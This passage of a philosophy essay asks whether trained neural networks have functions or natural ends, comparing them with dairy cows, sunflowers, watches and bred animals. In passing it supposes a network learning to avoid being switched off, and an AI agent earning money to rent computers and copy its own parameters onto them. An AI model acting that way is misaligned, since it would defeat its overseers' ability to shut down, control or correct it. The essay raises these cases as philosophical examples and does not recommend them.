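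A network's behaviour can still recover from disturbances. The character in CoinRun gets past an obstacle and continues to the end of the level, and a chatbot that hits an error while writing a program can try another approach. A homing torpedo also returns to its course when a current pushes it aside, though it can't mend a broken fin. A dog can both find its way back to its bowl and heal from cuts.

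A network needs more outside help to stay the same than it appears to. While it runs, its parameters usually sit in memory chips that leak charge, so circuits have to rewrite the stored values many times a second. This rewriting could be upkeep from outside, like someone re-tying a hammock, or self-upkeep, like a body replacing its worn-out cells. The comparison with a body works only if the network also helps to keep those circuits going.

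### Whether a thing keeps itself going

In 2009 the philosophers Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno built a theory of function on this kind of mutual dependence. On their organisational account, roughly, a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that maintains the part. The heart's function is to pump blood because the blood feeds the body's tissues and the body keeps the heart alive.

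On this account, hearts have the same function as they do on selected-effects theories, but for a different reason. The function depends on how the body works now, not on its ancestors, so the heart of Millikan's accidental double would have a function from the first beat. Hylomorphists who think that ends follow from form should find that attractive. The enactivists' argument about what is at stake for a living body starts from a similar idea.

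The circle has to be fairly complete. McShea and Babcock explain that the parts must help maintain and regenerate one another, a condition supporters call closure. A hurricane comes close, because it forms an eye and an eye wall that help preserve the storm by keeping the air flowing. But McShea and Babcock say that it lacks closure, because the warm, moist air that drives it comes from outside.

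Many parts of a dairy cow show closure. Her stomach, liver and heart all help to keep her alive, and she keeps them alive. Her surplus milk is different, because making it uses her energy and no calf drinks it. It helps to maintain her only because the farmer feeds good milkers and gets rid of bad ones. If we count the cow and the farmer as one system, the surplus milk has a function in that system, but it has none in the cow alone.

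Like a cow's surplus milk, a deployed language model's outputs do not directly maintain what produces them, and the model has no counterpart to the cow's stomach, which does help maintain her. Copying a name correctly does nothing to preserve an induction head, whose parameters stay the same whether it copies well or badly. Power stations supply the electricity and technicians replace the broken chips. Good answers help keep the model running only through people, by attracting customers whose money pays for power and repairs. If the customers leave, the company switches the model off, whereas a cow goes on digesting grass even if her farmer loses interest in her.

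This difference between bred animals and present models is large, but it doesn't support the transmission principle. The organisational account conflicts with the strong version. Suppose engineers trained a robot with a reward for repairing itself, and it learned to replace its own worn parts, including the parts that do the replacing. On the strong version, the repairs would serve only the engineers' ends, because the engineers chose the reward. On the organisational account, the repairs could have a function for the robot, for the same reason that healing has one for a dog.

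Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that the underlying goal of anything that evolves in the open is to persist, since whatever fails to persist disappears. Backpropagation, the usual way of calculating a network's gradient, can produce extremely complicated structures, but he says it doesn't give them this goal. A network might still learn to avoid being switched off as a means to something else, as Fourie's account of instrumental goals allows. Menezes finds it harder to classify computer programs that evolve by artificial selection, because they persist only by solving problems that people set them. Livestock are in much the same position, so his contrast between evolution and training is less sharp for bred animals than for wild ones.

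Reproduction only partly separates bred organisms from machines. Kauai's hens hatch their own chicks, while a model can't make another model simply by running, so somebody has to copy the file. But growers also copy seedless vines, and silk farmers arrange for their moths to mate. Mules are mostly sterile, and people breed them for work, yet a mule digests its food for its own benefit as much as a horse does. A better contrast is that a vine cutting still has to grow its own roots, while a copied file is complete as soon as the copying stops.

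Future machines might do more to keep themselves going. An AI agent could earn money, rent computers with it and copy its own parameters onto them. It would still need people to make the chips, but people need plants to make oxygen, so something can keep itself going while depending on others to some extent. How much dependence is too much is a hard question for the organisational account, and it already arises with silkworms.

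Hylomorphists have a further reason for caution. They attribute natural ends to plenty of things that don't maintain themselves.

| | Lasts without people | Repairs its own parts | Has natural ends, for a hylomorphist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feral chicken | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silkworm | No | Yes, if people feed it | Yes |
| Water | Yes | No | Yes |
| Watch | Until it runs down | No | No |
| Trained network | Until the hardware fails | No | Disputed |

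Neither water nor a watch repairs itself, yet hylomorphists hold that water has natural ends and a watch doesn't. So a model's failure to maintain itself is better evidence that it has no good of its own than that it has no natural ends.

### Grown or built

People who work on AI often say that large models are grown rather than built, meaning that engineers set up the training and then find out what it has produced. If that is right, a model may seem closer to a crop than to a hammock.

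The anthropologist Tim Ingold describes farming in similar terms in *On the Distinction between Evolution and History* (2002). He argues that farmers create the conditions in which plants and animals grow, by clearing, planting, weeding and tending, but don't make the plants and animals themselves. He finds the same idea among the Physiocrats, eighteenth-century French economists who thought that the land produces wealth and the craftsman merely rearranges it. He also cites Antiphon's buried bed.

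Much of this fits training, since engineers set up the conditions and wait. But a defender of the transmission principle can agree with all of it, because the principle was meant to cover parts that nobody put in place.

"Grown" is also a loose word, since we say that stalactites and debts grow. A vine grows by taking in water and minerals and turning them into more vine, whereas a network in training is changed by a separate procedure that works out how to adjust each parameter. That calculation uses the network's existing parameters, so what the network is already like affects what it becomes. But this isn't enough to make training a kind of growth, because a sculptor also looks at the statue before each blow.

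Anyone who uses growth to distinguish natural things from artifacts can't fully rely on Ingold, because he thinks houses grow too. He argues that a house comes from its builders' work rather than from the plan, and that it is never finished because its surroundings and its human and animal occupants keep changing it. He also thinks an organism's form emerges as the organism develops, and doesn't exist beforehand in its genes or anywhere else. Aristotle, by contrast, thought that a form already present in the growing animal directs its growth. So a hylomorphist can agree with Ingold about what farmers do but reject his account of growth.

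Crops such as maize grow in the fullest sense, but they still have imposed ends because farmers grow them for food. Even if a model grew like maize, its engineers' purposes could apply to it, and we would still have to ask whether it also had other ends.

### Guidance from outside

All these comparisons assume that a dog's ends come from within in some sense that a machine's might not. Babcock and McShea reject that assumption and think Aristotle was wrong to separate natural things from artefacts. On their view, everything that pursues a goal gets its direction from outside, so the explanation Aristotle gave for artefacts is the only kind that works.

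One of Babcock and McShea's examples is the young sunflower, which turns to follow the sun across the sky. The plant has machinery for bending its stem, but the information about which way to bend comes from the light. In a greenhouse with a fixed light, sunflowers stop turning from east to west. They call the light a field, meaning any larger physical structure that surrounds a smaller thing and can direct it. Because the field is present wherever the thing goes, it can bring the thing back after a disturbance. Dung beetles, for example, use the Milky Way to roll their dung in a straight line away from thieves.

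If McShea and Babcock are right, the wolf never had an inner nature for breeders to leave intact. A dog following a scent and a chatbot following a user's instructions would both get their direction from outside, and would differ only in how goal-directed they are. They think that even a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is slightly goal-directed, and that a beetle is much more so because it contains many levels of nested fields and many such systems working side by side.

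This theory gives every end an outside source, but it doesn't support the transmission principle, because the sun has no purpose to pass on to the sunflower. The theory requires only that something outside guide the thing, regardless of whether anyone chose the guide or why. A defender of the principle who adopted this theory would also have to say that wild wolves are no better off than machines, which no Thomist would accept.

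The theory itself faces a good objection. A moth flies towards a lamp and a cockroach runs away from it. Both animals can locate the lamp by the same light, so the difference in their behavior must come from the animals. Babcock and McShea accept that inner mechanisms are necessary, and they could trace the difference to earlier fields, such as the conditions in which each insect's ancestors bred. That would explain how the cockroach came to avoid light, but it wouldn't show that its present tendency to avoid light lies outside the cockroach.

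McShea and Babcock's later paper also makes the conflict with Aristotle smaller than it first appears. In a developing embryo, cells release substances that form gradients across the whole body, and these guide what each cell becomes. The paper describes the gradients as external to the cells but internal to the embryo. Aristotle's claim was about the whole animal, and even on McShea and Babcock's theory much of the guidance is internal to the animal, although the mother's body also contributes some.

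At that level, a bred animal and a trained network differ again. A puppy's own cells produce the chemical gradients that guide its growth, whether or not a breeder picked its parents, whereas engineers supply the loss that guides a network's training, either directly or through a reward model. Some engineers now have a model grade its own answers and then train it on the grades. This makes the model a little more like the puppy, but a separate procedure still has to turn the grades into new parameters.
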